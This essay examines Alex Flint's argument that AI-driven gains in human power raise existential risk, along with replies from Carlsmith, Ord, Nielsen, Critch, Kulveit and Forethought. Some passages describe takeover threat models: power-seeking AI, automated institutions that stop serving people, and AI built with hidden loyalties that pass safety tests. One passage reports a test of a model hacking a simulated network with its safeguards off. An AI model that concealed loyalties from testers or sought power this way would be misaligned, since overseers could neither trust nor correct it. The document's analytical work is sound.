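# Alex Flint's "AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists": the argument and the replies to it

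## The post and its route from automation to a fast gain in human power

*AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* is an essay by Alex Flint, an independent researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what people intend. Flint published it on 22 August 2021 on LessWrong, an online forum where alignment researchers post and argue. It argues for concern about existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Most such arguments start from a claim about what advanced AI will be like. Flint starts from the weaker claim that AI will let people build powerful systems that keep running without people inside them, that people will use and improve those systems, and that human power will grow quickly as a result. On Flint's reading of history, existential risk has been higher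 when human power grew quickly.

The "minimalist" of the title is a reader who wants to reach the conclusion with as few assumptions as possible. In 2021, people who worried about AI disagreed about agency, or goal-directedness, which is the property of a system whose behaviour makes most sense as choosing actions to reach goals. They also disagreed about how fast takeoff would be, meaning the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Andrew Critch, another alignment researcher, had been urging more attention to worlds in which many parties govern many AI systems, rather than a single system under a single owner. Flint takes no side on any of this, or on whether the first such systems will be new software or emulations of human minds.

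Early arguments about AI risk relied on a fast takeoff. Flint says later writers dropped this premise because they noticed that the situation looked worrying with or without it, though they never refuted it. Flint expects arguments for AI risk to stop relying on agency too. Understanding agency may well be central to solving the alignment problem, but a reader doesn't need to understand it to see that there is a problem.

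Flint's work usually involved this kind of stripping-down. An earlier post, *The ground of optimization*, uses one definition to cover both a computer program solving a problem and a team of people building a house. Each is an "optimizing system", which includes both the thing doing the optimizing and the thing it works on. OAK, a monastic community in the Berkeley hills, supported that post. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on humanity's long-run prospects, later awarded Flint $80,000 in a round of grants that ended in July 2021, just before "AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists" came out. *July 2021*, the fund's report on that round by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, quotes Flint's application. Flint wanted to find the "frames that we don't know we're using" in technical AI work, so that researchers could decide whether to keep them.

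Oliver Habryka, who wrote the entry on Flint, ranked the work among the best by independent researchers, but had a reservation. Habryka wrote that Flint's posts pare a problem down towards something more essential, but "I sometimes see something important being lost in the process." Habryka thought even this was useful, because it helps to show where the important parts are. Habryka cited several posts as examples. The minimalist essay was very probably one of them, since the fund's report links to it.

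### What a shorter argument buys

Four months before Flint's post, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) set out a much longer argument. Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, wanted to state every premise and give it a probability. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion; that make and carry out plans; and that understand the world well enough to see what gaining power would do for them. Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises hold.

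| Carlsmith's premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
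| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's premises together give a probability of about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that the estimate had risen to more than 10%. A reader can reach a lower figure by doubting any one of the premises. For example, a reader who gives the third premise 10% instead of 40%, and agrees with Carlsmith on the rest, gets about 1.3%.

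Carlsmith gives the second premise a 20% chance of being false, mostly because planning and strategic awareness might turn out not to be very useful, in which case people would use other kinds of AI. The second premise failing accounts for 13% of the total probability. Another 31% goes to the case where the first two premises are true but safe systems are not much harder to build than dangerous ones. Flint's argument still applies in both cases, while Carlsmith's does not. Flint's is arguably stronger in the second case, since AI that reliably does what people want would add to human power and nothing would take that power away.

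Carlsmith saw the problems with long chains of premises too. People may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case adding premises lowers the final estimate for no good reason. The conclusion can also be true when a premise is false, so the product is a lower bound on the probability of this kind of catastrophe. But Carlsmith also warns that using very few premises can hide conjunctions.

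That warning applies to Flint. "Humans will gain power quickly" is one clause, but it contains at least three claims: that people will manage to build powerful systems with no people in them, that they will deploy them, and that tinkering with them will produce results quickly. Flint also needs fewer premises than Carlsmith partly because his conclusion is weaker. Carlsmith estimates the chance of a catastrophe, while Flint concludes only that there is cause for concern and puts no number on it.

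Flint gets there in four steps:

1. **Attention.** AI may soon produce the first powerful systems that do not need people to run them, and that is reason enough to look at it.
2. **Concern.** People will deploy and improve such systems, human power will grow within years or decades, and growth of that kind has tended to raise existential risk.
3. **Intervention.** Developers are rolling out machine learning about as fast as supply and demand dictate, which suggests that nobody has coordinated on a safer pace.
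4. **Action.** Only a very strong impossibility argument could show that nothing can help, and nobody has one.

### People as building-blocks

The attention step depends on a particular sense of "power". Flint calls a system powerful when a small change to it could have a disproportionately large effect on the future of life on the planet. Finance, justice, government and international cooperation all qualify.

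Every powerful system so far has had people as building-blocks, meaning people whose work the system needs to keep functioning. Flint's plainest example is a court. If someone tries to file a lawsuit when all the judges, lawyers and administrators are missing, nobody serves the summons. Google's search engine is a less obvious example because it answers a query with no person involved, but people maintain the software, data centres, power generators and internet routers it runs on. Flint counts all of these people by taking the transitive closure of the system's dependencies, which means listing everything the search engine depends on, then everything those things depend on, and so on until the list stops growing. The list includes a huge number of people, and without them the search engine would stop working, as the court would.

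Flint says that the people who serve as a system's building blocks generally cannot steer it or shut it down, and that it need not serve their interests. So the first step assumes only that powerful institutions cannot run without the people inside them, not that those people keep them decent.

Some machines run without people. The Curiosity rover can carry out a few basic functions on Mars unaided, and the Clock of the Long Now, a mechanical clock meant to run for ten thousand years, will keep time whether or not anyone is around. Flint argues that neither has power in its own right, because any influence they have on the future goes through people who study the rover's data or talk about the clock. Until now, then, no system has had power without depending on people, and AI may be about to change that. Flint compares the situation to the discovery of an object in the solar system that looks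 and moves like no known planet, moon or comet. Astronomers should certainly look at it, but they would not yet have a reason to worry.

Flint's pared-down argument seems to miss a distinction between the people who keep a system running and the people who use it. Flint rules out the rover because its influence runs through people who look at its data. But the search engine's influence also runs through people, who read the results and act on them, and Flint counts it as powerful. Applied evenly, the rover's test would disqualify the search engine, along with any AI system that only gives advice, however many governments took the advice. The systems that clearly pass are ones that act on the world directly, for example by moving money or running factories. Flint could fix the test by asking only about the people who keep a system running. The rover would then need another reason to count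 as powerless, such as how little on Earth depends on it.

A system's dependence on people also comes in degrees, though Flint treats it as yes or no. A court would stop working the morning its staff left, while a search engine would keep running until the power failed or enough hardware broke. One could measure this dependence by how long a system would keep doing its job after everyone left. Automation had been lengthening that time for many systems long before machine learning.

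### Tinkering with every part

Flint moves from attention to concern by relying on two ordinary facts about people. The first is that they seek power. When a new kind of influential system becomes feasible, they have tended to deploy it to serve their goals, though they have sometimes coordinated not to. The second is that they are good at improving whatever they can tinker with. Flint's examples are airplanes, clothing, cookware, plumbing and cell phones.

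Nobody can replace part of a judge's mind, check whether the verdicts improve, and restore the original if they don't. Every powerful system so far has included human minds, so each has had parts that can't be improved by this kind of trial and error. A system with no people in it would be the first powerful one open to what Flint calls incremental improvement at all levels.

Carlsmith compares brains with computers to suggest how much room for improvement there might be. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern processor runs at around two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, while a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. Engineers can also edit and copy artificial systems far more easily than brains, which matters more for Flint's purposes. Carlsmith adds in a footnote that corporations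 have advantages over individuals but are still limited by human abilities in ways that a fully non-human corporation would not be.

The gain in power follows from these points. People deploy the new systems for their own ends and keep improving them over years or decades, the usual pace of human improvement. Human power rises at about the same pace. Flint's argument stops there, whereas many arguments about AI risk go on to claim that the machines will take the power for themselves. People might hold the new power for a few minutes before a single self-improving system seizes it. They might hold it for decades and then lose it to a web of AI services that nobody understands, or they might keep it until the end of the cosmos. In each case there is a period in which humans gain power, and Flint's argument needs only that. "Humans" here means humanity as a whole, and the post does not say which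 people gain the power.

The argument is less useful at the short end of that range. If people hold a new power for ten minutes and then lose everything, nearly all of the danger comes from the loss rather than the gain in power. A reader worried about that scenario still needs the older arguments about alignment.

The word "quickly" also raises a question. Airplanes improved over years or decades with human pilots in them, and steam power and electricity enormously increased what people could do while human minds stayed as they were. So improvement at all levels can't be necessary for a large gain in power, though it might lift a limit on how far power can grow.

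Computer engineers have a formula for this sort of ceiling, Amdahl's law. Flint doesn't use it, but it fits. Suppose people account for a share *h* of the time some process takes, and machines do all the rest *s* times faster than before. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

The factor never exceeds 1/*h*, however large *s* becomes. If people take up a tenth of the time, the process can go at most ten times faster, and if they take up a hundredth, it can go at most a hundred times faster. The limit disappears only when *h* reaches zero. Speed is not the same as power, and real institutions are messier than this. Still, the formula gives a reason to care about removing the last few people from a system as well as the first few.

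### How far AI works without people in late 2026

Flint later reviewed the post and judged that its arguments had become more relevant, applying "much more cleanly" to GPT-3 and DALL-E, a language model and an image generator, than arguments about agency did. That was a fair point about those systems, but it is weaker now that AI developers give their models long tasks to pursue on their own. The premise that AI systems will act like agents is much easier to accept than it was in 2021, though whether those agents can do without people is a separate question.

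Models come closest to working alone in software, where they can write code, run it and try again without human help. Keeping a system going is harder than finishing one task. A model that completes half of its tasks is fine when somebody checks the output, but a process of five such tasks in a row, with no checks or second attempts, would succeed about 3% of the time. At 90% per task, five in a row would succeed 59% of the time and twenty in a row only 12%. A system without people has to be very reliable, or very good at catching its own mistakes.

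Improvement has also been fast while people were still involved, although their removal was supposed to explain the speed. The broad improvements in machine learning models that Flint's review mentions came from companies full of human researchers and engineers, who are clear examples of building-blocks.

AI models also depend on people who work outside software. Technicians replace failed hardware in data centres, crews run and repair power stations, and chip factories need engineers and their suppliers' workers. If everyone stopped working, the most capable AI models would stop too, for the same reasons Flint gave for Google's search engine in 2021. On a strict reading, then, the development Flint said deserved attention has not happened yet.

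How much this weakens the argument depends on the step. The attention step, as Flint words it, is about systems that need no people. It remains a forecast, although a more plausible one than it was five years ago. The concern step requires only a fast gain in human power, and Amdahl's law suggests that taking most of the people out of a process could be enough to produce one. If AI agents did nearly all of the research that improves AI, the pace of improvement could rise a great deal even if technicians still replaced broken servers. The increase would be limited, because new models need new chips and power, and people would still determine how quickly those arrive.

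The looser premise, though, also covers the power loom and the automatic telephone exchange, which needed fewer people than before, whereas no powerful system has ever operated with no people at all. Once the argument is about degree, a reader has to judge how quickly people are dropping out of the process and which of the remaining ones slow it down. Those are disputed empirical questions, closely related to the debate over fast and slow takeoff that Flint hoped to set aside.

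## Whether more human power means more existential risk

*AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* argues from history that gains in human power increase existential risk. Humanity faces some existential risk today, Flint argues, and would face far less if people hadn't gained so much power over the past few millennia. People have also used power to cure diseases and feed billions, so without this argument a reader could accept everything Flint says about AI and power and still feel cheerful about a fast gain in human power.

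Flint leaves AI out of this comparison because using the danger of AI as evidence that human power is dangerous would make his argument for AI risk circular. He thinks that even without AI, a graph of existential risk against human power over ten thousand years goes "very much up-and-to-the-right".

Flint claims that increases in human power raise existential risk by default. He accepts that some rapid increases have lowered it, though he gives no examples, and that skilful AI development could lower it too.

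Flint compares humanity to a teenager who suddenly receives vast wealth, social influence and the ability to remake the physical world at will. This would go badly for a typical teenager and for other people. It might go well if the power arrived slowly, as the teenager grew wiser, or if it came with a "wise genie" that knew what was in the teenager's interest and acted only on that.

The comparison with a teenager is a little too favourable to humanity. Most teenagers grow up, but nobody knows whether civilisations do. Parents can also delay when a teenager starts driving, whereas humanity gives itself new power, so gaining it slowly would require people to hold back from something they want.

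### The charge of circularity

A commenter on the post thought Flint had the history backwards, because most technology reduces existential risk by giving people more ways to deal with threats like a meteor impact. Flint agreed that this was a benefit, but replied that existential risk comes from dangerous technology combined with a badly coordinated humanity. Humanity would have to be better coordinated than it is now to take on more power safely. Flint also argued that if developing bioweapons raises the risk, so does developing whatever makes bioweapons possible, and so on back through earlier precursors.

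The commenter then called the argument circular. If earlier inventions were dangerous only because they led towards bioweapons and AI, which might cause a catastrophe in future, then history has no example of progress that was an existential danger at the time. Flint answered that no existential risk could pass that test, because a past existential catastrophe would have left nobody to discuss it. Bioweapons have never caused one, yet people still count them as a risk. Flint said one can judge how close humanity was to danger at various times, and how badly coordinated it was.

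The commenter was objecting that technology had posed no existential risk at all until about 1945, rather than asking for an example of a past catastrophe. Nobody before then thought there was such a risk, and the commenter thought they were right. The commenter gave the example of Michael Faraday, the nineteenth-century pioneer of electricity, whose work could count as dangerous only as a distant step towards AI. Flint asked how the commenter would measure the risk at a given date, and whether it depended on what people believed at the time. The commenter didn't offer a measure, but conceded that Faraday's work might have contributed to existential risk. Only people who already feared AI would think so, the commenter added, so the argument "won't convince anyone who isn't already convinced."

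In Faraday's case, the argument is less circular than the commenter says. Electricity also runs the centrifuges that enrich uranium and the machines that synthesise DNA, so someone with no worries about AI could still see Faraday's work as a step towards nuclear war or an engineered plague. But the objection does expose a weakness. The dangerous end of Flint's graph depends on judgements about what nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens might do, rather than on past events, and a reader who rejects those judgements will see no upward line.

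The shape of the line also depends on how one measures risk. If precursors count, the line climbs gradually over centuries. If risk at a given date includes only catastrophes that people could cause at that date, the line is nearly flat until 1945 and then jumps. Flint's claim that risk has risen holds either way, but a single jump is much weaker evidence than a gradual climb that risk rises whenever power grows.

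### Ord's estimates, with AI left out

In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risk, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that each of these dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| All natural risks together, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
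| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other human-made risks, such as nanotechnology and lasting dystopia | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |

On these figures, engineered pandemics are more than 300 times as dangerous as all natural risks combined. The figures are judgements, and Ord says each could easily be three times too high or too low. If the pandemic figure is three times too high and the natural one three times too low, the ratio drops to about 37. MichaelA (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, thought even a factor of three was surprisingly confident for this subject. But even if the pandemic estimate were cut a hundredfold, it would still be about three times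 the natural total.

The natural estimate has better support, because humans have lived with natural risks for roughly 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If those risks had a 1% chance of wiping out humanity each century, the chance of lasting this long would be about two in a billion. At 1 in 1,000 per century it would be 14%, and at 1 in 10,000 it would be 82%. The reasoning is not conclusive, since only survivors can make this calculation. As MichaelA notes, it is also stronger evidence about extinction than about a collapse that some people live through.

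Engineered pathogens have no such record. People have been able to edit genes for about half a century, and even if Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 had applied throughout that time, humanity would have had a 98% chance of surviving. Survival so far is therefore almost no evidence for or against the estimate.

The table also supports a reply to the commenter's meteor example. On Ord's numbers, using technology to eliminate every natural risk would remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per century. A technology that raised the risk of an engineered pandemic by a hundredth of its current level would more than cancel that benefit.

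To avoid circularity, Flint's argument has to use the total risk without AI. Ord's estimates for the other human-made risks add up to about 9%, or 1 in 11, which is some 900 times the natural risk. But well over half of that comes from the "unforeseen" and "other" categories, for which there is the least evidence, and most of the rest comes from engineered pandemics. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage contribute only 0.3 percentage points between them. Without AI, then, the case that human power has made the world much more dangerous depends mainly on one technology and on several hazards that are speculative or unknown.

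In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord gave no new figures and said that none had "moved that far". He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, with no clear direction for pandemics or AI. Climate risk fell partly because people had cut emissions below the worst projections, which made the world safer. Scientists had also narrowed the range of likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which showed that extreme outcomes had been less likely all along.

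That distinction helps with Flint's question about measuring risk at a given date. We can't answer it from what people believed at the time, because they could have overestimated or underestimated the risk. The commenter could accept this and still say that the risk in Faraday's day was close to zero.

### High power and fast-growing power

Flint does not distinguish the claim that having a lot of power is risky from the claim that gaining power quickly is risky. The graph of risk against power bears on the first claim. It has no time axis, so it would look the same if humanity had taken twice as long to reach its current power. The teenager example illustrates the second claim, because the same power does less harm if it arrives slowly.

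If existential risk depends only on how much power humans have, reaching a dangerous level in ten years instead of a hundred brings the danger forward by ninety years but doesn't make it worse, so slowing down would only delay it. If the risk also depends on how fast that power grows, reaching the same level more slowly would be safer.

A single history can't separate the effect of how much power humans have from the effect of how fast it grows. Over the past ten thousand years, both have increased, along with population, wealth and the number of people doing science, and there is no case of humanity reaching the same level slowly. One can only compare periods, and the comparison doesn't favour a simple rule. The nineteenth century brought railways, the telegraph and electric power in a few generations, with hardly any existential risk at the time if precursors don't count. A weapons programme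 then raised the risk within a few years. This suggests that the kind of power people gain matters more than the amount or the speed.

Some fast gains have been protective. Ord says the fastest anyone had developed a vaccine before Covid was ten years, but several Covid vaccines were ready within a year. Ord also favors cleaner indoor air and sequencing that can detect an unknown pathogen in waste water, partly because research on them helps defenders without helping attackers. Risk does not simply rise with technical ability. The world's stock of nuclear warheads fell for decades after 1986 while technology kept improving, though by 2024 Ord thought the stock would probably start growing again.

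Ord gives a better reason than the trend to worry about speed: rapid progress in biology could open up new dangers faster and leave less time to anticipate and respond to them. Treaties, laboratory rules and vaccines all take time. If a workable defence takes ten years, people are exposed half the time when new weapons arrive every twenty years, and are never fully protected when they arrive every five. Flint's reply about coordination fits this argument well, since Flint attributes the danger to power growing faster than people's ability to manage it. But then Flint needs historical evidence about how quickly institutions adapt, and the post doesn't offer any.

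### Whether growth could shorten the danger

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) presents an economic model in which risk rises with growth at first and later falls. Aschenbrenner calls this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed that inequality follows the same path as countries develop. In the model, poorer societies accept extra danger to grow. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and survival matters more to them, so they spend more on safety. Faster growth raises short-run risk but can improve the odds of long-run survival, because humanity gets through the dangerous period sooner.

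Whether faster growth lowers the total risk depends on how much it raises the yearly risk, as a simple calculation (not Aschenbrenner's) shows. Suppose the dangerous period lasts a hundred years, with a 0.2% chance of catastrophe each year. The total risk is about 18%. If growth doubles in speed, the period lasts fifty years and the total falls to about 10%. But if the faster growth also doubles the yearly risk, the total is 18% again, and if it triples the yearly risk, the total is 26%.

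Flint's two claims can support opposite conclusions. If danger depends only on the level of power, and eventually declines as power grows, then gaining power quickly is a reason for optimism. To justify concern about a quick gain, Flint would need either the separate claim that speed adds danger or a reason to think the decline won't come.

The philosopher David Thorstad offers reasons of the latter kind in a paper on the value of reducing existential risk. Harris (2023), in *Summary*, sets out Thorstad's doubts about the model. The model ties risk to consumption, but the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. The danger of bioterrorism, for example, grows with people's ability to make and distribute biological materials, however much they consume. More work on safety also may not be enough. People would probably use the technology for deflecting asteroids for mining and military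 purposes too, which could make asteroids more dangerous. This counts against the commenter's use of a meteor to show that technology makes people safer. Even if the model correctly describes what societies ought to do, real societies may not do it.

Thorstad has also asked more directly why risk should decline if technology drives it and is advancing rapidly. Flint's graph assumes the same link between technology and risk, so Thorstad's doubts about a decline help Flint's case, though Thorstad was arguing that reducing existential risk is not as overwhelmingly valuable as some philosophers think.

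Thorstad is less helpful on the comparison of humanity to a teenager. Several writers, including Ord, have suggested that humanity's power is growing faster than its wisdom and that the danger will pass once wisdom catches up. As Harris explains, Thorstad examined two ways of making this precise. Humanity might coordinate in everyone's interest, but some countries already contain about 15% of the world's people. Presumably Thorstad's reasoning is that such a country already has 15% of the world's reason to prevent a catastrophe, so perfect coordination would strengthen the incentive less than sevenfold. Humanity might instead become more patient and give future generations the weight they deserve, but governments are unlikely to be much more patient than their voters. Thorstad doubts that either change would bring the risk below 1% per century. Flint doesn't need the risk to fall that far,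 since a modest improvement in coordination could still make a fast gain in power less dangerous. But "growing wiser" is a vague prescription, and Thorstad's attempt to make it exact shows that it may reduce the risk only a little.

Thorstad's case also has a gap. A commenter called Larks objected that AI is the main reason most people expect the danger to pass, and that Thorstad sets this possibility aside in a footnote. Flint leaves AI out of his history for a different reason, to avoid assuming that it is dangerous, but this also leaves out any protection AI might bring.

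### Nielsen's argument from undiscovered weapons

Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, reaches much the same conclusion without relying on a historical trend. His *ASI existential risk* (2025) starts by assuming artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work and can also act in the physical world. Like Flint, Nielsen thinks it is a mistake to rest the whole case for existential risk on whether such systems escape human control. He sees the underlying problem as the power they confer, whoever or whatever uses it.

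Nielsen asks whether the universe contains a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easy technology that could end humanity or kill more than 90% of people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a related idea the Vulnerable World Hypothesis, although his version also covers technologies that are expensive and difficult. Nobody knows of a recipe for ruin yet, but one candidate is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of normal biological molecules. Immune systems might fail to recognise them. Scientists who had been working towards them became worried enough to stop and publish a warning.

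In this argument, AI adds to the risk by speeding up discovery. It might quickly find dangerous technologies that people would otherwise have taken centuries to find, or never found, and it would reduce the expertise needed to use them. Developers can train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen expects other people to remove those safeguards or build models without them. Knowledge is also hard to split into safe and unsafe parts. Quantum mechanics, for example, contributed to modern medicine and semiconductors as well as nuclear weapons.

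Nielsen uses fire to argue that something cheap can do great damage, which many people doubt. One person can start a fire for nothing. In 2014 the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection and still lost $55 billion to fire, even after millennia of improving defences. A weapon a few orders of magnitude worse, with no time to prepare, would be much harder to defend against.

Nielsen gives the worry about speed a clearer basis than Flint does. Societies usually let innovation happen and fix problems as they appear, and Nielsen agrees that this has mostly worked. Someone in 5000 BCE who heard that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power might have expected ruin, but people developed the rule of law and better government. Nielsen worries that institutions may not be able to adapt again in the time available.

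There is some evidence that AI can already make expert attacks cheap. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a hardened simulation of a company network that the UK's AI Security Institute built with no deliberate way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, broke into it in all twelve attempts. *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题”，英国提醒企业：赶紧查漏洞！* (陈, 2026) reports that the quickest attempt took just over five hours and cost about $50, although nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the model extra access. Breaking into a company falls far short of ending humanity, but Britain's cybersecurity agency expects freely downloadable models to have similar abilities in 2027, which is more relevant to Nielsen's argument.

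Nielsen avoids the dispute about Faraday, but has to assume more about AI than Flint does. Nielsen also has to assume that nature contains recipes for ruin and that defences against them are harder to find. If either assumption is false, much of the argument fails. Nielsen thinks recipes for ruin probably exist. An acquaintance whose judgement Nielsen respects enormously thinks this extremely unlikely, and Nielsen admits that neither of them can prove their view.

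## Who would hold the power, and how people could lose it

In *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists*, Flint treats humanity as a single holder of power and takes no view on whether people later lose it. Flint expects people to deploy new systems for "their individual or collective goals", but the argument is the same whether eight billion people hold the new power or only one does.

In his later review of the post, Flint says the main worry should be humans gaining power quickly and misusing it, rather than humans losing it. The focus on misuse is new. The post bases its concern on a disputed historical pattern and makes no claim about what people will do wrong. Whoever misuses power is also usually a government, a company or a person rather than humanity as a whole. The new emphasis suits GPT-3 and DALL-E, the models Flint mentions in the review, since the obvious worry with a text or image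 generator is what somebody will do with it.

Flint thought the most useful next step would be to compare the argument with other accounts of AI risk. Two of them deal more with who has the power. In gradual disempowerment, people slowly lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture, with no sudden takeover. In power concentration, one person or a small group gains power at everyone else's expense. Flint argues for neither, but contributes the idea of powerful systems that run without people. Other writers explain why such systems could hurt most people even while human power as a whole is growing.

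### The appendix's three routes

An appendix to Flint's post lists three ways people might build such systems, each taken from another writer. Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles* describes goal-directed systems that people would deal with as intelligent beings, almost as a second species. Andrew Critch describes the gradual automation of factories, government offices, finance and eventually courts, which would make AI more like an environment people live in than a being they meet. Robin Hanson's *Age of Em* describes emulations, human minds running as software.

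Flint says each route suggests its own ways for people to lose power, but doesn't go into them. Goal-directed systems could take power. Automated institutions could keep running without doing anyone much good. An emulated judge would still have a human mind and might be as unwilling as the original to sign an unjust order. But whoever runs the computer could use the trial-and-error improvement Flint describes, going back to a saved copy of the judge and trying small changes until one of the copies signs.

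### How institutions could stop serving people

Critch gave his version in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, published in March 2021, five months before Flint's post. It begins with a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it doesn't much matter who walks in front. A "robust agent-agnostic process" is one that tends to reach the same end whoever carries out each step. Critch thinks competition between companies could be such a process, and tells a story about how it might end.

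The story starts with software that advises managers and soon does most of their work. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies, in industries like construction, materials and utilities, trade more and more with each other, until they form a network that needs nothing from companies outside it. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers have left with generous retirement packages. Goods become very cheap. Up to this point, the story is a version of the gain in human power that Flint describes.

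Then the companies start making deals too quickly for banks to handle, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, until nobody can survive.

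Keeping people in the courts doesn't help if the law gives them no grounds to object. Critch never automates the courts in this story, but they fail anyway because competition law depends on whether consumers are worse off. These consumers are getting plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to bring a case.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up. In the bank version, countries with strict rules have to loosen them or fall behind, and some people ask their governments to shut the network down. The governments find that this would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who relies on them. All the versions end the same way, so Critch doubts that fixing one company's AI would be enough, and would also try to reduce the competitive pressure. But Critch wrote all the endings, so the similarity between them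 doesn't show that real competition would be this strong.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains more carefully why institutions might stop serving people. People steer institutions deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. Institutions also have to look after people to some extent because they can't run without them. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen institutions without it. Replacing people with AI weakens both influences. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. If AI does the work, most people lose their wages, and with them their influence as customers.

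States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and everyday compliance. Governments had a reason to provide schools and extend political rights because they needed skilled workers and motivated armies. Suppose a government spends $10 billion on schools and later collects an extra $15 billion in tax because workers earn more. If AI takes over nine-tenths of the work those people would have done, the same schools would bring in only $1.5 billion. The government might still pay for them because voters want them, but it would lose money on them.

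The closest real examples are states that live on oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such governments can become less answerable to their citizens because they don't need to tax them and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. The comparison is suggestive, but oil money doesn't always have that effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remains one. So a country's existing institutions probably matter a lot, though Norway also still needs Norwegians to staff its courts, police and army.

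An automated court could serve a summons, unlike Flint's empty court, and might at first seem like an improvement, with shorter queues and fewer bribes. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI would then also start to write and interpret laws, and that the law could become too complicated for people to use without help from AI.

Some remedies would move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and gives the money to citizens, people can still buy food, but they now rely on the government for income, and it no longer depends on them.

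### Whether everybody would lose

Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks the process would leave some people very powerful. Davidson points out that wages may disappear but somebody will still own the companies, and by default the owners will be human. If AI systems earned a lot of money, governments could tax it. Davidson also can't see how the few dozen people running the leading states and AI companies would lose control if their AI was aligned (did what they intended). The AI would warn them what was coming, and they would be few enough to make a deal. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

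Kulveit replied to Davidson that people at the top often serve their institutions more than they control them. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but the King has very little say over the money. If government AI is loyal to the state as an institution, politicians could end up like the King, signing whatever they are given. One of Kulveit's co-authors on *Gradual Disempowerment* thought leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and then their AI does as it likes. Other leaders might have to make the same bargain to keep up.

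The example of the King may support Davidson more than Kulveit. One commenter noted that English kings didn't lose their powers quietly, since it took a civil war and an execution, and later an overthrow. The power also went to other people, mostly in Parliament, so the example shows that someone can keep a title and lose its power, but not that power can leave human hands altogether.

For most people, though, this disagreement matters less than it seems to, because they lose their wages and their hold over the state in both accounts. The accounts differ about whether a small elite eventually loses power too. Davidson finds the gradual story much more convincing as an explanation of how most people could lose power while a few keep it, without anyone planning it. Owning some shares may not protect an ordinary person. As another commenter put it, a worker who loses their savings can still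 earn a living, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension might starve.

### How a few people could take power

People could also lose power because somebody planned it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out their orders and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these groups can stop cooperating, so they keep some power. A ruler with AI that could replace them all would no longer need their support.

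This would take AI that is better than top human experts at skills such as strategy, weapons design and hacking, along with robots that can do physical work. In April 2025, Forethought considered these abilities far beyond existing systems. Nobody has an army of robots, but AI's ability to hack has since become much less hypothetical, as the AI Security Institute's tests on a simulated company network showed.

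Forethought worries about three things in particular:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of state could argue, quite plausibly, that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief. In a crisis, the armed forces might deploy it before anyone had settled what it should do with an illegal order.
- **Hidden loyalty.** Someone at an AI company could build systems that pass their safety tests but secretly serve one person. If those systems then helped to build the next generation, they could pass the loyalty on.
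- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials could keep the most capable AI for themselves. Rising costs and secrecy could both push in this direction, and so could a government decision to merge all the leading projects into one.

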